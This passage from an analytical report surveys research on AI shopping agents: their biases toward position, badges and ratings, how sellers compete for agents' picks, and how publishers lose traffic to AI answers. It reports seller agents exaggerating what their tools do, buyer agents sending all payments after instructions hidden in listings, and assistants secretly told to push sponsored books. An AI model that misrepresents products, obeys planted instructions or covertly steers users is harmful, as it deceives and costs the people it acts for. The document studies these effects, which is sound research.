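| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models chose more often from the top row, but they differed in which column they chose from most, so no single place on the page was best for a seller.

GPT-4.1's weight on ln(price) was −1.612, so a product moved from the bottom row to the top could cost e^(1.045/1.612) = 1.91 times as much and sell equally well. A £250 washing machine in the bottom row would sell as well as the same machine at £478 in the top row. The same move offset a 113% higher price for Claude Sonnet 4, but only a 17% higher price for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 figures are rough, because the experiment seldom doubled a product's price.

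In other ways the agents chose sensibly, preferring products that were cheaper, had better ratings and had more reviews. Their sensitivity to price was similar to published estimates for people. They also relied heavily on the shop's endorsement. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" tag raised that chance to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8% with either model.

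### When the model changes and the user doesn't

The choice of model also affected which products sold. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled only the products' positions and showed each model 1,000 pages per category. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire on 45% of the pages showing fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it on about 25%. Some stapler brands never sold. The imaginary shopper was the same throughout, so these differences came from the models.

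A software update could have a similar effect. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the researchers reran part of the experiment, the best-selling toilet paper had changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and the Fitbit Versa's share of watch sales had fallen by about 25 percentage points. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

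If many people had used this model to shop, Fitbit would have seen demand for the Versa collapse even though nobody had changed their mind about it. In the example of 1,000 washing machines, an update that switched the default from low energy use to a fast cycle would cut orders for energy-saving machines from 880 to 180. A search engine can also shift demand by changing its ranking, but a person who clicks on the new top result can still look at the product and reject it.

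Real markets would probably move less than this. Few users would say nothing about what they want, and people use agents from several companies, which do not all update their models on the same day. The experiment also gave the agents no product pages to read, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. It therefore measures how strong defaults can be when nothing counteracts them.

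### How agents compare with people

Position and labels also sway people, so an agent with biases could still be an improvement. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They gave 17 models pairs of similar products on separate pages and asked them to put the better one in the basket. In some trials they added a nudge below a product's name, such as a line calling it a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

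The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection, for four of the models and for the people.

| Feature | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Viewed first | 17 | 8 | −9 | −2 | 4 |
| Higher rating | 62 | 43 | 47 | 49 | 5 |
| Lower price | 25 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 9 |
| Nudge | 13 | 30 | 37 | 31 | 10 |

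Only the nudges had an effect on the people that was large enough to distinguish from chance. The agents reacted much more strongly, especially to ratings, which Cherep and colleagues note are often a poor guide to product quality. Nudges had an even larger effect when two products had the same rating and price, rising to 53 points for GPT-5.

Part of this difference is to be expected. The 30 people had different tastes, whereas an agent that knows nothing about its user has little to go on except ratings, prices and other information on the page. But the difference affects manufacturers whatever its cause. If one machine is rated 4.5 and its rival 4.4, people might split their purchases almost evenly, while nearly all agents might buy the first.

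Cherep and colleagues then told six of the models about a preference of the user's, such as a tight budget or trust in experts' recommendations. That preference dominated the agents' choices. Agents acting for someone who valued experts picked the product with the expert nudge almost every time and gave little weight to price or ratings. Most people don't mean their preferences so absolutely. A woman on a tight budget might gladly pay £10 more for a washing machine that will last twice as long. She has told the agent what she cares about but not how much, perhaps because she didn't think to.

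### What a description gives away

A fuller description might solve this problem. In *When Agents Shop for You* (April 2026), Alavi and Nozari tested how much an agent's behaviour reflects a description of its user. One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 shopped for wireless headphones by talking to another copy that played the seller. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer received a short portrait of its user, such as a graduate student who needed headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive stereo. The researchers assigned each portrait a maximum price, from $50 to $500, but didn't tell the buyer what it was. In the other half of the conversations, the buyer received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret.

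A third copy of the model then read each conversation and guessed the most the user would pay. For every $100 increase in the true figure, its guess rose by about $100 with the portraits but only $21 with the secret budgets. Even with the portraits, the guesses missed by $48 on average. Removing every mention of the user's job, possessions and way of life from the transcripts made little difference, because the information was in how the agent shopped, such as whether it hesitated over an extra $40.

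An agent asked to represent a certain kind of person asks the questions that such a person would ask, which Alavi and Nozari call role coherence. This is encouraging in one respect, because a few sentences about a user can influence a whole purchase. An agent given only a number shopped like a generic customer.

But the researchers, not real shoppers, set the maximum prices, and the same model played every part. The result therefore shows that the model's estimate of what a graduate student would pay matches the researchers'. A graduate student who loves music and has saved up for good headphones might get an agent that shops for a typical student. The portrait would then replace the model's general default with a stereotype, which may be closer to what she wants or further from it.

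Users who describe themselves to an agent also risk paying more. A seller that can work out that a customer would pay $200 has less reason to offer her a discount on headphones that cost $150. The seller in the experiment had instructions to be honest and didn't exploit this, but a real one might. Telling the agent not to mention money would not help much, because it reveals what the user would pay by doing its job well. Users who understand this may tell their agents less, which would leave the agents to rely more on defaults.

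### Asking the right questions

An agent can also fill gaps by asking. Visa (2026) tested this in the autumn with 22 models from 12 developers, in 15 scenarios such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). For a television, its requirements included Dolby Vision support, compatibility with a child's games console and a 30-day return period. It mentioned some requirements at the start and revealed others only in conversation.

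To pass, a model had to discover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable. The models passed 57% of their attempts. Google's and Meta's best models passed 82%, and the worst model passed 29%. Wahba reports that many agents misunderstood the shopper or did not know which questions to ask, such as whether the television needed to work with games.

The 57% figure excludes lucky guesses, so it is stricter than the share of shopping trips that met the shopper's needs, although it is sometimes described that way. A user would worry more about wrong or unjustified purchases. Visa found that 54% of failed attempts still ended in a purchase, which is about 23% of all attempts.

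The models were also inconsistent. Each one tried each scenario three times and passed all three only 34% of the time. That figure would have been 19% if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, and 57% if each model had always passed or always failed a given scenario. Some combinations of model and scenario were therefore easier than others, but whether a given shopper got what she needed still depended heavily on luck.

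The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44%. This fits the idea that good questions lead to good purchases, although passing was partly defined by uncovering the requirements. Real shoppers may be harder to serve than the simulated one, which had a complete list of requirements. For example, a person who has never heard of Dolby Vision can't say whether she needs it until someone explains it.

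An agent's questions can also influence the answers it gets. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats the choice of questions as a possible way to steer purchases.

An agent that asks its user about noise but never about repairs will tend to find her a quiet machine, even if she would have cared more about repairs. But a changed choice isn't always a worse one. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which an AI system's persuasion made people much more likely to pick sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the book, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people kept it.

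### Better models and longer memories

Newer models and agents that remember their users may close much of this gap. ACES offers some support for this. When only one product on a page matched a colour, brand or budget that the user had stated, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it every time. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes with brands or budgets and missed the colour in 3.8% of trials, compared with 13.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5.

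The position effects were harder to remove. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the effects did not change significantly for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row less but the third column more. Replacing the screenshot with a plain text list did not remove the effects either.

These tests measure different abilities, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Finding the only pink stapler shows that an agent can follow a stated preference, while choosing among eight suitable staplers shows how it decides when the user's stated preferences don't settle the choice. In another test, the researchers showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose the higher-rated product 7% of the time, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time.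 Over the same period, the failure rate of OpenAI's models fell from 72% for GPT-4o to 15% for GPT-4.1.

Still, a user can make an agent rely much less on defaults such as position by stating one true preference, though the agent may take her too literally. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore position and put price first, its weight on ln(price) went from about −1.6 to −9.2. At the new weight, even if the top row still added 1.045 to a product's score, it would offset a price difference of only 12%, instead of 91%.

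Research from October 2026 is mixed on whether position bias persists. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller could charge because of each marketing cue, found a strong bias towards products listed first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed little position bias when they chose independently from randomly ordered lists, and that people showed more. The bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

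Position bias is also the easiest default to correct from outside the model. An agent could read the same list in several random orders and buy the product it picks most often. But this would not remove the differences in market share between models, because Allouah and colleagues had already shuffled the positions when they measured those shares. Claude Sonnet 4 would still buy the Fitbit Inspire far more often than GPT-4.1 would.

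Memory could help with those differences, because an agent that knows its user's preferences can rely less on its model's defaults when choosing a watch. It should work best for things people buy often. A year of toothpaste orders gives an agent plenty of evidence, but most people buy washing machines too rarely for their last purchase to be a good guide to the next. Remembered preferences also go out of date when someone has a baby or moves to a smaller flat.

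A user's purchase record can also conflict with what she says. Gal and Elkin-Koren imagine a consumer who believes she spends her food budget mainly on healthy food, while the data show she buys a lot of chocolate. An agent that follows the data will keep buying chocolate, and one that follows her stated wishes may fill the cupboard with food she doesn't eat. More data won't settle which of these she would endorse, but the agent could ask her.

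Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents therefore need to learn when to act alone and when to defer to their users. Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of delegation, so a sensible agent would ask when the answer could change an important choice. If all twelve remaining washing machines are white, it has no reason to ask about colour. But if only some have parts that a repairer can replace, asking about repairs could affect how long she keeps the machine.

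## How sellers compete for the approval of purchasing agents

If twelve washing machines meet a user's stated requirements and her agent's defaults determine which one it buys, each manufacturer has a reason to learn those defaults. Manufacturers have always studied shoppers, but thousands of agents may run on the same AI model, and a seller can test its products on that model as often as it likes.

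### Ratings, badges and paid places

The table shows how much more a seller could charge after each change without losing sales, as implied by the results from ACES, the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built. A negative number is the price cut the seller would need to keep its sales.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
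| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

If GPT-4.1 were choosing, a £400 washing machine whose rating rose from 4.4 to 4.5 would sell about as well at £670.

Advertising could still pay despite the "Sponsored" tag, because a sponsored product usually gets a better place on the page. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of choosing a machine in the bottom row. If the manufacturer pays to move it to the top row with the tag, the chance rises to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether the advertisement is worth buying depends on which models the shop's visitors use.

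### What a sentence is worth

A seller can't award itself a badge, and it can raise its rating honestly only by satisfying customers, but it can rewrite its product description in an afternoon.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures how large a price increase a single added sentence can offset. The researchers showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones offset a 13% price increase. A recommendation from audio experts offset 20%, while a warning that few were left offset less than 2%. On a coffee machine, the audio experts' recommendation offset only 2%, so relevance had some effect on GPT-4o's choices.

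Other models reacted differently. The experts' recommendation was worth 14% with Llama-3.3-70B but under 2% with Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude Sonnet readily switched to the cheaper product. When the prices were equal, the low-stock warning made GPT-4o more likely to choose the headphones and Claude Sonnet less likely.

Measuring the effect of one sentence took 1,152 choices, which software can collect without any customers. A shop that tests two versions of a page on people may need 20,000 visitors to detect a small difference. The researchers also showed that testing with software is worthwhile. They scored nine sentences and retested the best one, and its effect was 13 percentage points larger than the average of the nine.

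Sellers can already buy services that track how often ChatGPT and Perplexity mention a brand. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes these services and proposes a system that does the same for individual products. Sellers still have to guess what users have told their agents, and a model update can make the results out of date.

### One rewritten description

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could do the rewriting. For each of eight kinds of product, they recorded which items a buying agent chose on 200 pages. They then picked one product at random from those that had made any sales, and gave a second model a picture of the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. They instructed this model to suggest a new description without inventing features. They then put the new description on the same 200 pages and ran the buying agent again.

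On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was buying, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buying model, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other six, market share rose by 9 to 24 points. If the averages weight all eight products equally, those six combinations account for about nine-tenths of the total gain. A seller who tries this once will probably see little effect, but one who keeps trying may eventually find a description that works very well.

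Only one seller changed its description in each test. Market shares add up to 100%, so if every seller hired the same help, they could not all keep their gains.

### When every seller rewrites

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when all the sellers compete this way, using newer models. The products were ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect data from Instagram. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on the same 360 questions for its platform to learn which ones it could answer. Each tool had an AI seller that knew what the tool returned and was instructed only to get it chosen more often. Buying agents read the descriptions and picked a tool for each question, and the sellers could rewrite their descriptions 19 times.

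All five seller models began to claim more than their tools could deliver. Four of them (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) exaggerated only mildly. Buyers in their markets got answers about as often as before, and slightly more often in most of these markets, because longer feature lists helped them match tools to questions.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other's most successful claims until their tool descriptions were nearly the same. The buying agents then mostly chose whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list. Their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking a tool at random. In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that told sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild.

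Even mild exaggeration could weaken the reward for quality. The best Amazon tool won 63% of the choices with the original descriptions, 49% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions, and 21% when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote them. With DeepSeek's descriptions, a company that had spent money making the best tool would have lost most of its customers. The buyers would hardly have noticed, because most of the lost choices went to other tools that worked.

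### The advantage of answering first

When sellers make offers in conversation instead of posting a price, how quickly they reply can matter too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer might want two particular dishes and outdoor seating. Her agent had to search for restaurants, ask about anything their listings left out, compare offers and pay. If the meal met all her requirements, she gained its value to her minus the price; otherwise she gained nothing.

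The agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. The advantage was smallest for contractors dealing with GPT-4.1, which took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

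Taking the first of several equally good offers does not hurt a customer, so the bias does harm only when a later offer would have been better. A business that knew about this bias would still have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good food. The order of the search results, by contrast, had little effect on the leading models.

Most models in the experiment also contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, which counts against the idea that agents will compare far more options than people do. Showing them 100 restaurants instead of three made their choices worse, reducing customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, then accept a poor offer because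 it arrives early.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and this bias looks fairly easy to correct. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute, then deliver them together in random order. The bias matters less in an ordinary web shop, where every price is already on the page.

Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with false credentials, made-up popularity or text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not. The fake instructions often led those three models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

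### How a platform and its sellers can exploit the same bias

A seller's description is only part of what an agent sees, because the platform decides the order of the products. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates what happens when both sides learn from experience. Each round of the model works like this:

1. The platform ranks six products. It decides how far the ranking depends on quality and how far on what sellers pay. It also decides which products get a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes a similar product look better.
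2. Each seller decides how aggressively to write its description and how much to bid for a high place.
3. An agent buys one product. It gives each a score and is more likely to choose products with higher scores.
4. The winning seller keeps its price minus its costs and its bid, and the platform takes a share of that bid.
5. The platform and the sellers adjust, repeating whatever has earned them more.

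The agent's score for a product is:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, so a consumer who buys it gains 0.41. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32, so she loses 0.12. But quality and price together raise the best product's score only 0.054 above the worst's, while first place in the ranking adds 1.30, about 24 times as much.

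The platform discovers that it earns more when it gives bids more weight. Sellers discover that bidding moves them up the page, where the agent picks them more often. The platform and sellers don't need to communicate or know that the agent is biased, because each side sees only that a certain action is profitable. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, "vertical" because a platform and its sellers do different jobs instead of competing for the same customers. It involves no agreement, which is what competition law mostly looks for.

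Affonso ran the model 100 times for each combination of who could learn.

| Who learns | Average gain per purchase | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody (products ranked by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects simply added up, consumers would lose 17.4% when both sides learned. They lost more than twice that.

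When the platform ranked products by quality, sellers' persuasion helped consumers. Affonso's explanation is that better sellers earn more on each sale and so have more reason to invest in their descriptions. But writing descriptions costs nothing in the model, so a more likely reason is that persuasion works best near the top of the page, where ranking by quality puts the best products. Persuasion still helped consumers when bids determined two-thirds of the ranking, and did harm only when bids determined all of it.

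The model shows how harm could arise without an agreement, but two of its assumptions make that harm more likely. First, the platform earns money only from bids, so it loses nothing when customers get bad products. A real shop also earns money on sales and wants its customers to come back. Second, the agent gives quality very little weight. In ACES, by contrast, an extra 0.3 stars helped a product more than moving from the bottom row to the top, with all three models. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from both sides learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6.

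Affonso reports that sellers' profits as a group fall when they bid. A seller who bids may do better than one who doesn't, but the agent still buys only one product per round, so the sellers pay more to compete for the same number of sales. It is therefore misleading to say that both sides profit, and "collusion" is an odd name for this bidding.

### When the assistant does the selling

A company that runs an assistant can go further than a shop, because it can tell the assistant what to recommend. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this works on people. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine, and the rest talked to an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software had secretly marked a random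 fifth of the books as sponsored.

The last column of the table shows how accurately people could name the promoted books afterwards. Those who had noticed nothing scored zero.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
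| Assistant with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give about 20% in the middle column, so moving a book up the list did little, while persuasion roughly tripled the chance that people chose it. In the third group, 22% of people noticed any bias, and in the last group 15% did. The labels and the warning helped people recognise the promoted books, but the fall in sponsored choices was small enough to be due to chance. Sponsored books did best when the assistant raised doubts about the other books or said little about them, which a label on the sponsored book does not reveal.

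The books cost at most $10 and participants were not spending their own money, so people might resist more when buying a washing machine. But a real advertiser could promote products to the people most likely to want them, instead of at random.

Advertising in assistants, a milder form of this competition, is now a real business. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August their annualized revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Amazon has begun a trial that lets American companies buy space in ChatGPT through Amazon's own advertising system (Adams, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*, 2026).

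OpenAI says it labels the advertisements in ChatGPT and that they don't influence the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a separate system chooses them. A language model in that system reads the conversation and nominates advertisements that might suit it. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that an auction follows.

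If this account is right, ChatGPT's advertisements are closer to the neutral placements in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than to the persuasion. They still depend on human attention, because a person has to see them. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether ChatGPT's answers ever favour an advertiser. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) analysed who sees advertisements on the free and cheaper versions, not whether the answers favour advertisers.

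The arrangement also changes who learns what people want. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how advertisers can send records of their sales back to OpenAI. OpenAI can then compare what people asked for with what they bought, while a washing machine maker may know only that an advertisement led to an order.

### Will sellers please agents instead of people?

The best reason to expect this is that many agents share the same weaknesses. Affonso points out that a sales tactic that works on one person often fails on the next, while agents running on the same model tend to react in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer finds a sentence that lets it charge those agents 13% more for a £400 washing machine. The sentence brings in an extra £52 per machine and costs almost nothing to print. A quieter motor might cost £20 a machine, so a manufacturer with a limited budget may well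 start with the sentence.

Differences between models limit how much sellers can gain by tailoring their descriptions, since a sentence that works on one model may have no effect on another. But there are far fewer main models than shoppers who use them, and a seller can test its descriptions on each model.

Agents also have habits that favour honest sellers. They penalise sponsored products, and they can read a warranty that a person would skip. Most importantly, Cherep and colleagues found that agents respond far more strongly than human shoppers to ratings, which come from people who have used the product. An agent that nearly always picks the higher-rated product gives manufacturers a stronger reason to satisfy their customers than human shoppers do.

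Suppose a false claim about noise raises the chance that GPT-4.1 picks a machine from 10% to 15%. The machine has 1,000 reviews averaging 4.5 stars. If about 30 angry buyers each left one star, the average would fall to 4.4 and the chance to about 7%. The manufacturer would also have to pay for returns. Honest selling can instead increase sales and reduce returns. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2025 study in which shopping assistants run by sellers did both.

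This protection works only if buyers notice the problem, report it soon enough, and leave genuine reviews. They will notice a loud machine on the first day, but probably not that it uses 10% more electricity than its description states. They may take five years to find out that nobody can repair it, and by then the manufacturer has stopped selling that model. Sellers therefore have most to gain from pleasing agents instead of people on qualities like these, where human shoppers were already easy to mislead.

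The market that Tang and colleagues built had no such protection. Buying agents saw no ratings or sales figures, and sellers faced no penalty when a tool failed. The researchers suggest that platforms publish each tool's actual output next to its description. A shop could similarly show how many buyers returned each washing machine model and why.

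## What publishers lose when people read answers instead of pages

Agents that choose between washing machines rely partly on reviews and buying guides. When an assistant answers from a guide, the reviewer can lose both income and evidence of whether readers found the guide useful.

Suppose 1,000 people search for a quiet washing machine, and 400 open one guide while 300 open another. Half of the first guide's visitors return to the results within seconds, while most of the second guide's visitors stay, which gives the search engine a reason to rank the second guide higher. If an assistant instead reads both guides and answers all 1,000 people, there are no visits to compare. People may rate the answer, but a good rating doesn't show which guide made it good.

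Readers may not learn where an answer came from. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited how AI models with web access cover Canadian news. In 54% of cases with ChatGPT and 81% with Gemini, the answer contained enough of the original reporting to reduce a reader's need to visit the source. ChatGPT named a Canadian source in the text of 54% of its responses, and Gemini in 2%. Paywalls gave little protection, because the models usually found the same story free elsewhere.

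### How often an answer leads to a visit

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, measured how often people go from ChatGPT or Google to another website (a referral). They used browsing records from American desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's web search to more users. They found at least one referral in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it, compared with 10% for Google.

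A query is one search, while a session is one conversation, which may contain many questions. Suppose someone runs five Google searches about washing machines and opens a page after two, for a referral rate of 40%. If she asks ChatGPT the same five questions in one conversation and opens one page, the rate is 100% per session but only 20% per question. Counting by session therefore makes ChatGPT's referral rate look too high next to Google's. In July 2025, the only month with good records of individual messages, just 1.3% of messages were followed by a referral.

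But many ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with the web, which makes ChatGPT look worse in the comparison. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech might not have visited a website anyway. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people typed, so they compared ChatGPT sessions with search queries that came amid similar browsing, such as visits to reference sites. The gap was still about 33 percentage points. Different tasks probably don't explain all of it, although people with similar browsing can still be doing different tasks.

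ChatGPT also sends people to different kinds of sites than Google does. Ad-funded sites received a share of ChatGPT's referrals that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, and social media's share was 15.7 points smaller. Reference sites' share was 13.1 points larger, and software tools, academic sites and developer sites also had larger shares.

A site can have a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's and still get far fewer visitors from ChatGPT. Google sent 31.5 million visits in these records, and ChatGPT sent 168,000. A site with 1% of Google's referrals and 5% of ChatGPT's would get about 315,000 visits from Google and 8,400 from ChatGPT. If its Google visits fell by 3%, it would lose more visits than ChatGPT sent.

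The evidence on whether ChatGPT reduces ordinary searching is mixed. After households began using it regularly, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for a few weeks, but after about five months were 39% below their earlier level. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly gradual decline among people who adopted AI models in 2022 and 2023. However, people choose when to start using ChatGPT, and whatever prompted them, such as a new job, might have changed their searching anyway.

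OpenAI created a better test in February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Shi and colleagues compared households that already used ChatGPT without accounts with households that used Google's Gemini. They found no detectable overall change in ordinary searches, but households that had searched little before cut their searches by about 36%. The effect may be larger now, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google.

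### The same articles in three languages

Google also answers many queries itself. In May 2024, it made AI Overviews standard in the United States. These are AI-written summaries that usually appear above the ordinary results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the summaries' effect on Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of the visits each article gets from search engines.

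About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. Readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe, where AI Overviews did not become standard until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, from December 2023 to December 2024.

| Edition | Average monthly search visits per article before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
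|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits. The actual average was 5.45% lower, and a similar comparison with French gives a gap of 4.82%. Most of the fall in English visits therefore had causes other than AI, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall to AI.

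The method assumes that the editions would have kept moving in proportion without AI Overviews. The result is somewhat sensitive to this assumption. If something else made the English and German trends diverge after May by more than 40% of their largest divergence before May, the estimate could become statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia doesn't sell ads, but they calculate that a site that did might have earned $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month from those visits.

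### Why the estimates differ

An experiment on Google's users produced a much larger figure. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a browser extension that 1,065 Americans installed early that year. For a random group, the extension removed AI Overviews without leaving a gap on the page. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it didn't, or 38% fewer. Agarwal and Sen later revised this to 39.8%. The summaries reduced visits to publishers but did not change clicks on Google's sponsored links.

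The 38% drop applies only to searches that triggered a summary, about 42% of the total. If the other searches led to 0.61 clicks each, clicks across all searches would fall by about 16%. The Wikipedia estimate includes readers in countries that did not yet have AI Overviews. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. These rough calculations suggest that the two studies' results differ much less than the 5% and 38% figures imply.

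Results also depend on the kind of search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in the spring. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A site that answers questions therefore has more to lose than one people search for by name. Xu and colleagues also cite Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan for a 15% fall in Wikipedia traffic, but the October 2026 version of that study gives the lower figures above.

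Stories about individual publishers are often more dramatic. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. But that period starts two years before AI Overviews launched, and journalists are more likely to write about publishers with unusually large losses.

Zhao and Berman (2026) studied commercial news publishers more systematically in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. Before May 2024, direct visits to publishers' sites fell moderately, while visits from search were stable. Both fell afterwards. Google also changed its ranking algorithm in August 2024, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the later decline AI Overviews caused.

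About 75% of the top publishers tried to protect themselves by telling AI companies not to crawl their sites. Zhao and Berman found that visits to large publishers' sites fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they did this, relative to publishers that had not. A panel of human visitors showed a similar but less certain fall, so the drop was probably not just fewer crawler visits. One explanation is that people think of a newspaper less often when AI answers stop mentioning it.

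### When content cannot pay for its replacement

A publisher can survive losing some visits, but only if its work still pays for itself. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how costly information on the open web can become subcritical, meaning it no longer generates enough to reproduce itself.

Suppose a reviewer spends £10,000 a year testing washing machines for a buying guide, and visits to the guide bring in £12,000. If AI answers replace a quarter of those visits, the guide earns £9,000, which no longer covers the testing. A reviewer who can spend only what the guide earns will test fewer machines the next year. The smaller guide will probably attract fewer readers, leaving even less money for testing the year after. A hobbyist who spends nothing on a page doesn't have this problem.

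Chan shows that this can happen even if publishers are truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and users are rational. The AI platform sends publishers too few visitors because it gives too little weight to how future content gets made. An assistant that sent more people to the guide would lose some of their attention, while its competitors could use next year's guide just as freely.

The loss of measurement can make this worse:

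1. More people read AI answers, and fewer visit the sources.
2. Search engines get less evidence about which sources are good.
3. Ordinary search results get worse.
4. More people turn to AI, which reduces visits again.

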